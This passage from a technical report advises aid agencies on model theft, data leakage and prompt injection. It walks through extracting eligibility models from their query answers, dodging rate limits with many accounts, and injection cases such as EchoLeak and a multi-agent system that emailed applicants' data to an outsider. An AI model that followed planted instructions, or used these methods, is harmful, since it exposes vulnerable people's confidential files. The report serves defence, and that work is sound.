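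A copy of a model may also leak the original's training data. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tested this on a classifier trained on photographs of 40 people. Earlier researchers had needed about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one recognisable face, which implies about 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues sent 41,216 queries, built a close copy from the answers, and reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy without querying the original again. The faces looked the same as those reconstructed from the original model's parameters.

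Copying matters mainly for models that the agency trained or fine-tuned itself, since anyone can download an unmodified open-source matcher.

### Solving for the weights of a simple score

Suppose an agency decides who gets aid with a logistic model, which turns 20 facts about a household into a probability of being poor:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₂₀*x*₂₀ + *b*))

The attacker wants the 20 weights and the constant *b*. If the model returns *p* exactly, the attacker can rearrange the formula:

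ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₂₀*x*₂₀ + *b*

The attacker knows the left side and every *x*, so each query gives one linear equation. With 21 unknowns, 21 queries are enough if none of the equations follows from the others.

The attacker's simplest choice is to set every fact to zero in the first query and raise a different fact by 1 in each of the others. If the first answer is 0.1192, *b* is ln(0.1192 / 0.8808), or −2. If adding one child raises the answer to 0.1824, the result is ln(0.1824 / 0.8176), or −1.5, so the weight for children is 0.5. The attacker can also use 21 ordinary households that differ enough from one another, and these queries would not look strange in a log.

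Tramèr and colleagues recovered logistic models for several public datasets this way, with an average of 41 queries and never more than 113. The number of queries depends on how many facts the model uses, not on the size of its training set. They also copied a larger model that they had trained on Amazon's prediction service. Copying it took 650 queries, 70 seconds and about seven cents, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

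### Rounded and yes-or-no answers

Rounding makes each equation less precise. If the model in the example rounds to two decimal places, it returns 0.12 and 0.18, and the attacker can conclude only that the weight for children is between about 0.40 and 0.56. The attacker can narrow this range by asking about a household with ten more children instead of one more. The model then returns 0.95, which puts the weight between 0.48 and 0.51. An agency that rounds its scores should therefore also reject queries about implausible households.

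Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places did not affect the attack on logistic models with several classes. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still worked much better than one that used only the model's decisions.

If the model answers only yes or no, the attacker looks for the point where the answer changes. The attacker starts with one household that qualifies and one that doesn't, queries a household halfway between them, and keeps halving the remaining gap. Ten queries locate the change to within a thousandth of the original gap. The score at that point equals the cut-off, which again gives an equation. The attacker can learn only the relative sizes of the weights from such equations, because doubling all the weights and the cut-off would leave every decision the same, but that is still enough to game the rule.

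This attack took an average of 2,050 queries, 50 times as many as with exact probabilities. At the same ratio, copying the 20-fact model would take about 1,050 queries. Another attack trained a substitute model and repeatedly queried the original on the cases about which the substitute was least certain. After an average of 827 queries, the substitute agreed with the original more than 99% of the time.

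These figures assume that the attacker can enter any household's details. An applicant to a programme like Togo's Novissi would have to change his phone use to make even one query. A model that uses a questionnaire is easier to copy. A broker could ask 2,000 real applicants what they answered and whether they qualified, then train a substitute on their replies without the agency seeing any suspicious queries.

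Many poverty models use decision trees, which require a different attack. The attacker changes one fact at a time until the returned number jumps, which reveals where the tree splits. Tramèr and colleagues copied a tree with 26 end points from the prediction service BigML in 1,150 queries. Some services accept forms with missing answers, which reduces the number of queries needed. Copying a tree with 318 end points took 29,609 queries with incomplete forms and 101,057 without them. The researchers suspected that models that average many trees, such as random forests, would be harder to copy, but did not test any.

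### Substitutes and exact recovery for deep networks

An attacker copying a deep network may want either its parameters or a substitute that gives the same answers. A substitute can agree with the original almost everywhere and still have quite different parameters. For example, doubling a unit's incoming weights and constant while halving its outgoing weights leaves every answer unchanged. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, therefore warn against treating agreement as proof that an attack has recovered the parameters.

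A substitute model is enough to game a rule and often to craft adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues used 11,125 queries to copy a small network with 2,225 parameters from its confidence scores, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. When they had only labels, copying similar networks took about 108,000 queries on average and reached 99.16% agreement.

A model that returns embeddings reveals far more per query, because each answer contains hundreds of numbers. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) trained imitations of text-embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere for under $300 each, including the cost of the queries. Copying is probably easier when the attacker correctly guesses which public model the original started from. The cost may differ for a face matcher, which is a different kind of model, but an agency's matcher should never return embeddings to outsiders.

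Recovering the parameters exactly is much harder. Most attacks exploit units that output zero until their input passes a threshold. For example, a unit that computes max(0, 2*x* − 6) stays at zero until *x* reaches 3, so the network's output bends there. With many inputs, the bends form a surface, and its tilt reveals the unit's weights relative to one another. The attacker recovers the first layer, uses it to calculate what the second layer receives, and continues layer by layer. An attacker who sees only labels has to follow the boundary between two labels and look for bends in it.

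Cryptographers have improved these attacks quickly. In 2020 the attacks needed the network's raw scores. In 2024 researchers showed that labels alone were enough, but part of their attack took exponential time, and a faster method followed in 2025. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, then carried out what they believe is the first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks without any inside access. The target networks classified small images and had four or six hidden layers of 16 units. The attack recovered every unit except those that were never or almost never active, and the copies matched the originals on at least 98% of random inputs.

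The attack took about 5 billion queries for a four-layer network and 106 billion for a six-layer one, although each had only about 14,000 parameters. At 1,000 queries a second, the first would take about two months and the second more than three years. Ito and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knows the network's design and can enter any numbers, while a registration system accepts only photographs.

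Deeper networks pose a further problem for the attacker. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) found that a single unit that is almost always active can stop the attack, and that catching such a unit switching off becomes exponentially harder with depth. The paper suggests recovering the unit's weights from later layers instead, and Ito and colleagues built on that technique. Biswas and colleagues gave their attack information that no outsider would have, including the target's internal values, but their copies of two CIFAR-10 classifiers agreed with the originals only 56% and 58% of the time. On present evidence, an agency doesn't need to worry that someone will recover a modern face matcher's exact parameters through yes-or-no queries.

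### Copying commercial language models

Language models are far too large and complex for these attacks, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of several. To choose a word fragment, a language model first computes a list of *h* internal numbers. Its last layer multiplies them by a table of weights to give one score for each of the tens of thousands of fragments in its vocabulary. Every list of scores is therefore a mixture of the same *h* patterns. After slightly more than *h* queries, each new list is a mixture of earlier ones, which reveals *h*. The same lists also reveal the table, except for an unknown mixing of its columns.

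Companies did not show users all the scores, but they did show probabilities for the most likely fragments and let users raise or lower the scores of chosen ones. Carlini and colleagues used these options to work out the remaining scores. They recovered the last layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they measured only the layer's width, for under $200, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then restricted these options. The last layer is a small part of a model, but its recovery showed that options meant to help developers could reveal parameters that the companies kept secret.

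Someone who only wants a language model with similar abilities can use distillation, training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In the same month, OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek in a letter to a US congressional committee, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Tangermann, in *Anthropic Furious at DeepSeek for Copying Its AI Without Permission*, reports that Google complained of campaigns that queried its Gemini chatbot up to 100,000 times.

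These reports are good evidence that the companies take copying seriously, but weaker evidence of how well it works, because they are the companies' own accounts of their competitors. Anthropic says it identified the culprits from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and signs of the computer infrastructure behind them, and that industry partners corroborated some of its findings. Its post does not include that evidence, and it uses the accusations to argue for limits on chip exports. Computer Weekly and Tangermann both point out that the accusers face complaints about using other people's work without permission. The US government has since made accusations too. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) describes an advisory of 8 September from the National Security Agency, but adds that the disclosures don't show how much China's AI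 industry owes to distillation.

### Captured and shared machines

A thief who takes a phone or laptop can often copy the model file. If the file is encrypted or inside an enclave, the thief can still measure how long each layer takes to run and how much memory it reads. For example, a layer that reads 4 million bytes of weights, at four bytes per weight, has a million weights and might connect 1,000 units to 1,000 others.

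Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, watched the traffic between an Nvidia graphics processor, its memory and the main processor. They recorded only the timing, size and addresses of the transfers, so encrypting the data would not have stopped them. Many steps looked alike, and the researchers misidentified about 30% when they judged each one separately. They therefore borrowed a method from speech recognition, which uses the surrounding words to work out an unclear one. They recovered the types, sizes and connections of the layers, but not the weights. Knowing the design raised the success rate of their targeted adversarial examples to 75.9%, up from between 14.6% and 25.5%.

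An attacker may not need physical access to a machine to learn about the model running on it. Carlini and colleagues cite work in which someone running programs on the same server as a language model could find the sizes of its hidden layers. This is a reason not to run a secret model on a server shared with strangers.

**Electromagnetic traces** can reveal the weights too. A chip gives off faint radio signals that depend partly on the numbers it is processing. An attacker with a probe can feed in known inputs, predict the signal for each possible value of a weight, and keep the value whose predictions best match the measured signals. The attacker needs time with the device and many measurements. A processor that does thousands of multiplications at once is harder to read than a simple chip.

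These measurements matter most for a fine-tuned matcher installed on many devices, because one stolen device could help an attacker fool all the others.

### What each defence costs

| Defence | Cost to the attacker | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Returning only yes or no | About 50 times as many queries for a logistic score | Staff can't see which cases are close to the cut-off |
| Rate limits | More time or more accounts | Delays when many people arrive at once |
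| Query monitoring | Has to spread queries out and make them look normal | False alarms, and a log of who asked about whom |
| Perturbed answers | Has to average many answers | Wrong decisions near the cut-off, if the noise affects decisions |
| Watermarks | Risks identification if the owner can test the copy | A few deliberately wrong answers |
| Hardware protection | Has to query or measure the device instead of copying a file | Suitable devices and more maintenance |

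**Returning less detail** is usually the best defence, because applicants rarely need a probability with four decimal places. The agency can show more detail to the few staff who review borderline cases.

**Perturbed answers** include random noise. If the noise in a log-odds score has a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging 100 independent answers to the same query reduces it to 0.05. The system can return the same noisy answer whenever someone repeats a query, but the attacker can then query many slightly different households and average those answers. The agency should add noise only to the score it displays, so that no family loses food because of it. The decisions then contain no noise, so an attacker can still copy the model from them.

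Training with differential privacy doesn't prevent copying either. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a useless model that ignores its training data and sets every weight to zero. This model is perfectly private but easy to copy. However, the privacy guarantee of a model trained with differential privacy also covers any copy of it.

An owner can **watermark** a model by training it to give unusual answers to a set of secret inputs. If a suspect model gives the same answers, it is probably a copy. This might help a company in court, but an armed group won't let anyone test its copy. In an eligibility model, a secret input could also match a real family, who would then get the unusual answer.

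**Hardware protection** makes it harder to copy the file from a stolen device, though the physical attacks on enclaves described earlier limit how far an agency can rely on it. It does not prevent someone from copying the model through queries. Hiding the pattern of memory addresses would stop the attack by Hu and colleagues, but it slows the device.

**Rate limits and monitoring** fail mainly because attackers can use more accounts. Suppose an agency allows 20 queries a day per account. One account would need 53 days to send the 1,050 queries needed to copy the yes-or-no model, but 53 accounts could send them in a day. Suppose also that caseworkers typically send 200 queries a month and an alarm goes off at 400. An attacker with 12 accounts could finish in a month with about 90 queries from each, less than half the number a caseworker typically sends.

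To detect this, the agency has to link the accounts, for example through shared payment details or matching times of use. A patient attacker can avoid both. Anthropic describes one reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. When the company banned an account, another replaced it.

Monitoring can still make large-scale copying harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims, based on what it calls early evidence, that new methods have cut the data copiers collect by around 90% to 99%. Even if that is right, it would not protect a simple model. Blocking 99% of 16 million queries leaves 160,000, more than 150 times the number the attacker needs to copy the eligibility model.

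Unlike a company with millions of customers, an aid agency can limit who gets an account. If it gives accounts only to named staff, in person and with a second login factor, an attacker has to recruit or deceive one of them. A public website where anyone can check their eligibility lacks this protection, so the agency should assume that somebody will copy the eligibility rule.

### An open rule or a secret one

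An **open rule** lets people find errors and question unfair criteria. A mother who knows that the rule counts children under five can notice that the agency recorded two instead of three. Auditors and community leaders can ask why the rule penalises a tin roof that another charity donated. Publishing the rule also gives every family the same information. If the rule is secret and brokers copy it, only families who can pay them tend to learn how to qualify.

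Supporters of a **secret rule** reply that publishing it invites everyone to game it at once. In the Nairobi experiment described earlier, disclosing an ordinary rule based on phone use increased its error by 23%. Even temporary secrecy can be useful, since a one-month emergency programme may end before anyone has copied its rule. Publishing a model's parameters also gives everyone white-box access, which can endanger the people in its training data. Some models contain training records. Tramèr and colleagues recovered recognisable images of handwritten digits from a kernel logistic regression model, which stores some of its training examples to compare with new inputs.

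Explaining individual decisions makes the rule behind them easier to copy. If an agency tells a rejected family that it would have qualified with one more child, the family learns where the cut-off lies. A broker who collects these explanations can reconstruct the rule from far fewer cases than yes-or-no answers would require. An agency that gives useful reasons should therefore not count on the rule staying secret.

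An open eligibility rule is usually better if it relies on facts that staff can check and families can't easily change, such as age, disability and household size. If a rule works only while nobody understands it, the agency should first try to replace the facts that are easy to manipulate. If that isn't possible, the agency can keep the weights secret for a short programme, but it should still publish which facts count, let an independent auditor test the full model, and allow appeals to a person who can overrule the model.

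A fine-tuned face matcher is different, because publishing its millions of parameters would greatly help an attacker and do little for applicants. Adversarial training may also make a matcher easier to copy. The agency should keep the parameters secret, publish the matcher's error rates for each group, and explain publicly how staff review matches and how to challenge a decision. Before it publishes any model trained on personal data, it should run the membership audit assuming that the attacker has the model file.

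## Using language models with confidential files

Most aid workers surveyed already use language models run by a company, though few will train a model themselves. A caseworker who pastes a file into a chatbot discloses it to that company, even without an attack. An assistant that searches the files can leak them in several more ways, and text in a letter from a stranger can change what it does.

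### What staff put into AI tools

The best evidence on how humanitarians use AI comes from two surveys by the Humanitarian Leadership Academy, a training organisation, and Data Friendly Space, a non-profit that builds AI tools. *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence in 2025?* (2025) covers 2,539 people in 144 countries and territories. The follow-up, *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026), covers 1,729 people.

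| Respondents who said that | May–June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| They had used AI tools for work | 93% | 95.3% |
| They used them daily or weekly | 70% | 75% |
| Their organisation had a formal AI policy | 22% | 23.3% |

In 2026 only 13% of respondents from local organisations reported having a policy, compared with 31% at international charities and 39% at UN agencies. About two thirds of AI users relied on commercial tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot.

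Neither survey used a random sample. The organisers advertised the 2025 survey through their own networks, newsletters and social media, and anyone who felt connected to the sector could answer online. They warn that this probably attracted people with better digital skills and a more positive view of technology. The 2026 respondents also chose to take part. Nearly half worked in sub-Saharan Africa, and the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using AI in 2026?* shows the heaviest concentration in Nigeria. The 95% figure is therefore likely too high for the whole sector. The policy figure counts respondents, not organisations, and some respondents may not know whether their organisation has a policy.

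In 2026, another 29.8% said they used AI agents, but it is hard to tell what they meant because the 2025 report called ordinary chatbots "commercial AI agents".

Nobody has measured how much confidential data aid workers enter into language models. One interviewee in Yemen used AI to design a spreadsheet for finding duplicate registrations but did not upload the register. Another, in Lebanon, paid personally for a safer tool to handle sensitive data. Both were careful and had volunteered to talk about AI, so little can be inferred from them about other aid workers. Devex's *The AI skills global development professionals need in 2026* reports that development professionals use AI mainly for reviewing documents, translation and daily operations. Reviewing or translating a document normally requires giving it to the tool, so an agency should assume that some staff have already entered personal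 data.

### Following a question through the assistant

The case-file assistant described earlier keeps its passages and their embeddings in an index. When a caseworker asks a question, the system scores every passage by its cosine similarity to the question, *q*·*d* / (|*q*||*d*|), where *q* is the question's embedding and *d* is the passage's. It sends the highest-scoring passages, say the top ten, to the language model along with the question and the operator's instructions. The model returns its answer, usually a few words at a time. The application then stores the question and answer in a log, and the provider may keep its own log.

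Data can leave at almost every step:

| Place | What can leak | Who could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Questions and retrieved passages | Its staff, an intruder, or a government that can compel it |
| Index | Every passage and embedding | Anyone who copies the database |
| Retrieval | Passages the user may not read | Another member of staff |
| Answer | Confidential details in any wording | Anyone who receives it |
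| Encrypted traffic | The topic of the conversation | An internet provider or a state |
| Logs | Questions and answers together | Administrators, or a thief |

The provider of the embedding model may receive far more text than the provider of the language model. Building the index with a hosted embedding model requires sending it the whole archive, while the language model receives ten passages per question.

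Retrieval can leak confidential text when the system ignores who is asking. The similarity score measures only how close two texts are in meaning, so if a nutrition worker asks about families in Block C, the nearest passage may come from a rape survivor's file. Telling the model not to reveal such passages is a weak defence, because it has already received them. The system should exclude every passage the user isn't allowed to read before it ranks the rest. It should check current permissions for each query, because a copy of the permissions made when the index was built will still include people who have since changed jobs. Saved conversations need the same restrictions as the files they quote.

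### Recovering text from embeddings

In 2023 Morris and colleagues showed that an attacker can reconstruct text from its embedding, using a method called vec2text. This matters because some organisations store embeddings instead of text, believing that nobody can read them. One network guesses the text from the stolen embedding. The attacker computes the embedding of the guess, and a second network compares the two embeddings and corrects the wording. The attacker repeats the correction several times. The attack requires access to the model that produced the stolen embedding. If that model is commercial, the attacker needs only an account.

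Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted the attack to newer commercial models. They trained it on web passages for about two and a half days per commercial model, using five professional graphics processors, then tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. The table shows how often it recovered the exact text, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces:

| Embedding model | General instructions | Health-related instructions |
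|---|---|---|
| GTR-base (open model) | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 18.5% | 31.6% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% | 47.4% |

Many of the inexact guesses were close in meaning. But the health texts were requests to a chatbot, often with stock openings such as "What are the symptoms of", which may have made them easier to recover. Elaasar and Lopes did not test clinical notes, measure how often the attack recovered names, or try passages as long as those in a typical index. They also allowed at most five rounds of correction, so an attacker who used more might do better. In its best setting, the original vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

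An agency should therefore protect embeddings as carefully as the files. In most retrieval systems, a thief doesn't need to reconstruct text from the embeddings, because the index also holds the passages. Reconstruction matters when an agency keeps its text on its own servers but stores the embeddings in a rented database, or when it deletes a person's file but forgets to delete the embedding. Adding random noise to the embeddings is not a reliable defence. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) trained a network to remove the noise and could then recover much of the underlying text.

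### What encrypted traffic reveals

Encryption hides the words of an answer but not their length. An encrypted message is typically as long as the original plus a constant, so when a provider sends an answer one word fragment at a time, anyone watching the connection can record a sequence of lengths and delays. Answers on the same topic tend to produce similar sequences.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether encrypted traffic could reveal the topic of a conversation with a language model. They put 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering to 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the encrypted traffic. They estimated that if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering, the classifiers for 17 of the models could find 5% to 20% of those conversations with no false alarms.

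The estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. Even if none of the 11,716 unrelated questions had caused a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as one in 3,900. At that rate, if a classifier found 20% of the target conversations, only about 7% of its alarms would be correct. McDonald and Bar Or also advise caution about these projections.

A government watching an aid agency's office has an easier task, because sensitive topics are much more common there. If one conversation in 20 concerned sexual violence, about 98% of alarms would be correct at the same error rates. This assumes that the classifier recognises that topic as well as it recognised near-identical questions about money laundering. Nobody has tested that assumption.

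Providers can add random padding, send several fragments together or insert fake packets. Each measure weakened the signal, but none removed it completely. OpenAI and Microsoft have added padding, and McDonald and Bar Or, who work for Microsoft, think this probably makes the current attack impractical. An agency can also have the application wait for the whole answer before sending it, which leaves only the total length and delay visible.

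### Instructions and data in one channel

A language model repeatedly estimates the probability of the next fragment given all the fragments before it:

P(*t*ₙ₊₁ | *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ)

Prompt injection is possible because a language model processes the operator's instructions, the caseworker's question and an applicant's letter as one sequence of text. Training can make the model favour the operator's instructions, but nothing in the calculation prevents it from following instructions in the letter.

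Database programmers once had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. They solved it by sending commands and data to the database separately. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* against expecting a similar fix for language models. He compares a language model to an official whom a stranger can always confuse into misusing his authority.

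A flaw known as EchoLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that can read a user's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an outsider could steal confidential data by sending an employee an email with hidden instructions, without the employee clicking on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions, and write an answer that made the employee's software send the data to the outsider's server.

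The security company Aim Security found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. The company said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

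Copilot had permission to read everything it leaked, because the employee did. The danger came from combining text from an outsider, confidential files and a way to send data out of the organisation. Aid agencies that used a language model with their case files would often create the same combination, because those files contain many letters, statements and messages from people outside the agency.

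### Limiting what an injection can do

Filters that look for malicious instructions have often failed against attackers who adapt to them, as Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo*. An agency should therefore assume that an injection will sometimes succeed and limit the damage it can do.

Permissions limit how much data an injection can expose. If an agency has 5,000 files and a caseworker may read 40, an injection during her session can expose at most those 40. David C recommends a stricter rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more access than that person. An assistant summarising an applicant's letter could then access only what the applicant could see.

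**Blocking the channels through which data can leave** prevents the kind of leak that EchoLeak allowed. The application can show answers as plain text, without images or links, and the agency can block the assistant from the web and email. Partial blocks are weaker. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an assistant may send email, an injection can hide the data in a plausible message. With every channel blocked, the assistant can still give a false answer, for example that a family has reported no threats, or reveal confidential information in an answer that the caseworker then forwards.

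**Separating untrusted text from actions** is necessary if the assistant has to do more than answer questions. The best-known design is CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich. Suppose a caseworker asks the assistant to send a summary of Amina's file to her clinic. One language model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the file, summarise it and email the summary to the clinic. A second model reads the file and writes the summary, but cannot take any action. If a letter in the file contains an instruction to send a copy elsewhere, the program has no step for that. The system also records where each piece of data came from, and can check before each action whether the recipient is allowed to have it.

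CaMeL can fail when several assistants that use it work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one assistant searched a database, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The coordinator included a summary of the database in its instructions to the messenger. The summary contained an instruction planted in the database, and the messenger followed it and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and untrusted data between assistants separately. On a larger set of tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each assistant protected on its own, and 0.0% with the fix.

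This defence makes the assistant less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their version did so, though the loss tended to shrink as models improved and was modest for the strongest ones. Ma and colleagues tested ten other defences and found that most either made the assistant considerably less useful or left it insecure.

CaMeL protects much less against false information. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that gave an assistant false data instead of instructions. These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence and 23.1% with CaMeL. In the example, the email would still go to the clinic, but it might name the wrong medicine. Ordinary injections succeeded only 0.2% of the time even without a defence, probably because recent models are better trained. But the study used a fixed set of these injections, and Ma and colleagues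 found that fixed sets often make defences look stronger than they are.

Human approval can stop a wrong message or payment if the screen shows the recipient and the full content. It would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the user's software sent the data automatically. People also stop looking closely. If a caseworker approves 40 messages a day and one in 2,000 is malicious, she will see one about every 50 working days. It makes sense to require approval only for actions that could do serious harm, so she has time to read each request.

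Precise requests also help protect against attacks. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when users told the assistant to do whatever a document asked. A caseworker should ask for a summary of a letter and decide for herself what to do about it.

### Whether anyone can solve prompt injection

David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that anyone who can't tolerate the remaining risk should consider not using a language model for the task. He wants developers to focus mainly on ordinary software rules that limit what the system can do, whatever the model outputs.

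In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI also calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams, but it has more confidence in training as a defence. The company trained a language model to attack its web-browsing agent, then used the successful attacks to train the agent to resist them. It expects this to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. It also advises users to limit the agent's access to their accounts and to check its requests for confirmation.

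The difference is partly due to the products. A browsing agent is useful because it can read any page and act on it, so OpenAI cannot remove those abilities and keep the product. A humanitarian agency can do without most of them. Making attacks less frequent may be enough for a company that can refund a bad purchase, but an agency cannot undo the disclosure of a shelter's address. The NCSC's approach is therefore better for confidential files. CaMeL also places protection outside the model, though it protects the choice of actions better than the accuracy of answers.

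### Commercial, private or local

An agency can buy accounts on a commercial service, pay a provider to run a private instance for it alone, or use its own computers to run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

| | Commercial service | Private instance | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can access prompts | Provider, under its standard terms | Provider, as far as the contract allows | The agency's administrators |
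| Who may receive a legal demand | Provider or agency | Provider or agency | Agency |
| Traffic that outsiders can observe | Yes | Usually | None, if staff connect only within the office |
| Work for the agency | Accounts and staff rules | Also the contract, permissions and audits | Also hardware, patches and testing |
| Prompt injection | Possible | Possible | Possible |

A **commercial service** is reasonable for public reports, training materials and letters that identify nobody. Removing the names from a case file is not enough to make it suitable for such a service, because the remaining facts may still identify the person.

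An organisation considering a **private instance** should judge it by the contract rather than by the word "private". The contract should state how long the provider keeps prompts and logs, whether it may train on them, which employees and subcontractors can read them, in which countries it stores them, and how quickly it will report a breach or a legal demand. These terms should cover the embedding model and the index as well as the language model. Even with such a contract, a court could order the provider to hand over data, or an intruder could copy it.

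A **local model** keeps files away from providers. The 2025 survey report describes an international organisation in Lebanon whose IT staff built an assistant that runs offline on the office's own server. Colleagues use it daily to interpret technical documents and explain security incidents. This shows that a field office can run such a system, though the account is the organisation's own and includes no security test. The IT staff also fine-tuned the model on the organisation's data. An agency should avoid doing this with case files because the model may memorise them.

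Running a model locally is not automatically safer, because the agency then has to patch the server, restrict its administrators and protect it from seizure. An agency that struggles to secure a registration website, as WFP did in Gaza, may do this worse than a specialist provider. A model that fits on an office server is also likely to be weaker than the best commercial ones, and weaker models tended to lose more of their usefulness under the version of CaMeL that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested.

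For files that could get someone killed, a local assistant that only finds and summarises passages is the best of these choices if the agency has the staff to maintain it. It needs no access to email or the web, and it can link each statement to the source passage in the agency's own system for a caseworker to check. Without those staff, the agency can use an ordinary search tool that enforces file permissions, which will find the same files without a language model. For less sensitive files, a private instance is usually adequate. The agency should offer staff at least one approved tool, because a ban with no alternative leaves them to choose between working more slowly and using a personal chatbot account.

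## Deciding whether the system may be deployed

An agency cannot tell whether a finished system is safe by testing the model against each attack separately, because a defence against one attack can make another easier and attackers can combine methods. The agency also has legal duties, and it must plan for breaches, deletion requests and its departure from the country.

### Defences that weaken each other

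Adversarial training can make a model leak more about its training data. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, trained models to recognise 38 people from 1,900 face photographs. They then ran a membership attack, which guesses whether a photograph was in the training set, on equal numbers of training and new photographs. It was right 55.85% of the time against an ordinary model and 68.83% against an adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy rose from 57.43% to 75.67%. All six defences they tested increased the leakage.

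The attack exploits adversarial training, which makes the model resist changes to its training photographs more than changes to new ones. The attacker computes an adversarial version of a photograph and checks how confident the model remains about the right person. The hardened face model still recognised 99% of adversarially altered training photographs, but only 77.63% of altered new ones. Even so, if the attack on this model were equally accurate for training photographs and new ones, a positive result would raise a 2% suspicion that a photograph was used in training to only about 4%.

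Hardening can also make a model easier to copy. Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, copied classifiers that read house numbers in street photographs. After 15,000 queries, the copy of an ordinary model was right 57.17% of the time, while the best copy of a hardened model was right 65.39% of the time. After 50,000 queries, these figures were closer, at 84.29% and 86.76%, and the copy of one hardened model was slightly less accurate than the copy of the ordinary model. The attacker saw full confidence scores, so the effect on a system that answers only yes or no is unknown.

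Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed how seven defences affect eight risks. They suggest that most side effects come from overfitting and memorisation. If a defence makes a model treat its training records more distinctively, for example, membership inference gets easier. Nobody had studied 14 of the 56 pairs, and they tested two of those themselves. The table shows how six of the defences change seven of the risks:

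| Defence | Adversarial examples | Poisoning | Copying | Membership inference | Recovery of records | Facts about groups | Unequal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Lower | Can still work | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Removing outliers | Lower | Lower | Untested | Higher | Untested | Untested | Higher |
| Watermarks | Untested | Must stay possible | Easier to prove | Untested, probably higher | Untested, probably higher | Untested, probably higher | Possibly higher |
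| Differential privacy | Mixed | Mixed | Untested | Lower | Lower | Mixed | Higher |
| Training for equal treatment of groups | Higher | Higher | Untested | Higher | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Explaining decisions | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher | Mixed |

The table shows whether each risk rises or falls but not by how much, and some of the increases may be too small to matter. Explaining decisions raises almost every risk, but the agency should still give a rejected family the reasons it owes them, in words and without scores or gradients.

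Some defences can't work together. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) predicts a conflict whenever one defence relies on a weakness that another removes. Most watermarks, for example, are a mild form of poisoning, so a good defence against poisoning may erase them. *Amulet* (2025), a Python library for measuring how a defence changes other risks, could help an agency's technical staff check for such conflicts. They should run every relevant attack on the finished system with all its defences switched on, because results from separately defended models can't be combined.

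### Attackers who combine methods

An attacker who can add records to the training data can learn more from the model about other people's records. For example, a simple model might label a record by a majority vote of its three nearest neighbours in the training data. To find out whether a woman's record is there, the attacker adds two exact copies of it, one with the right label and one with the wrong label, and a near-copy with the wrong label, then queries the model once with her record. If her record is in the data, the three nearest neighbours are her own record and the two exact copies, so the model returns the right label by two votes to one. If it isn't, the near-copy is the third neighbour and the model returns the wrong label.

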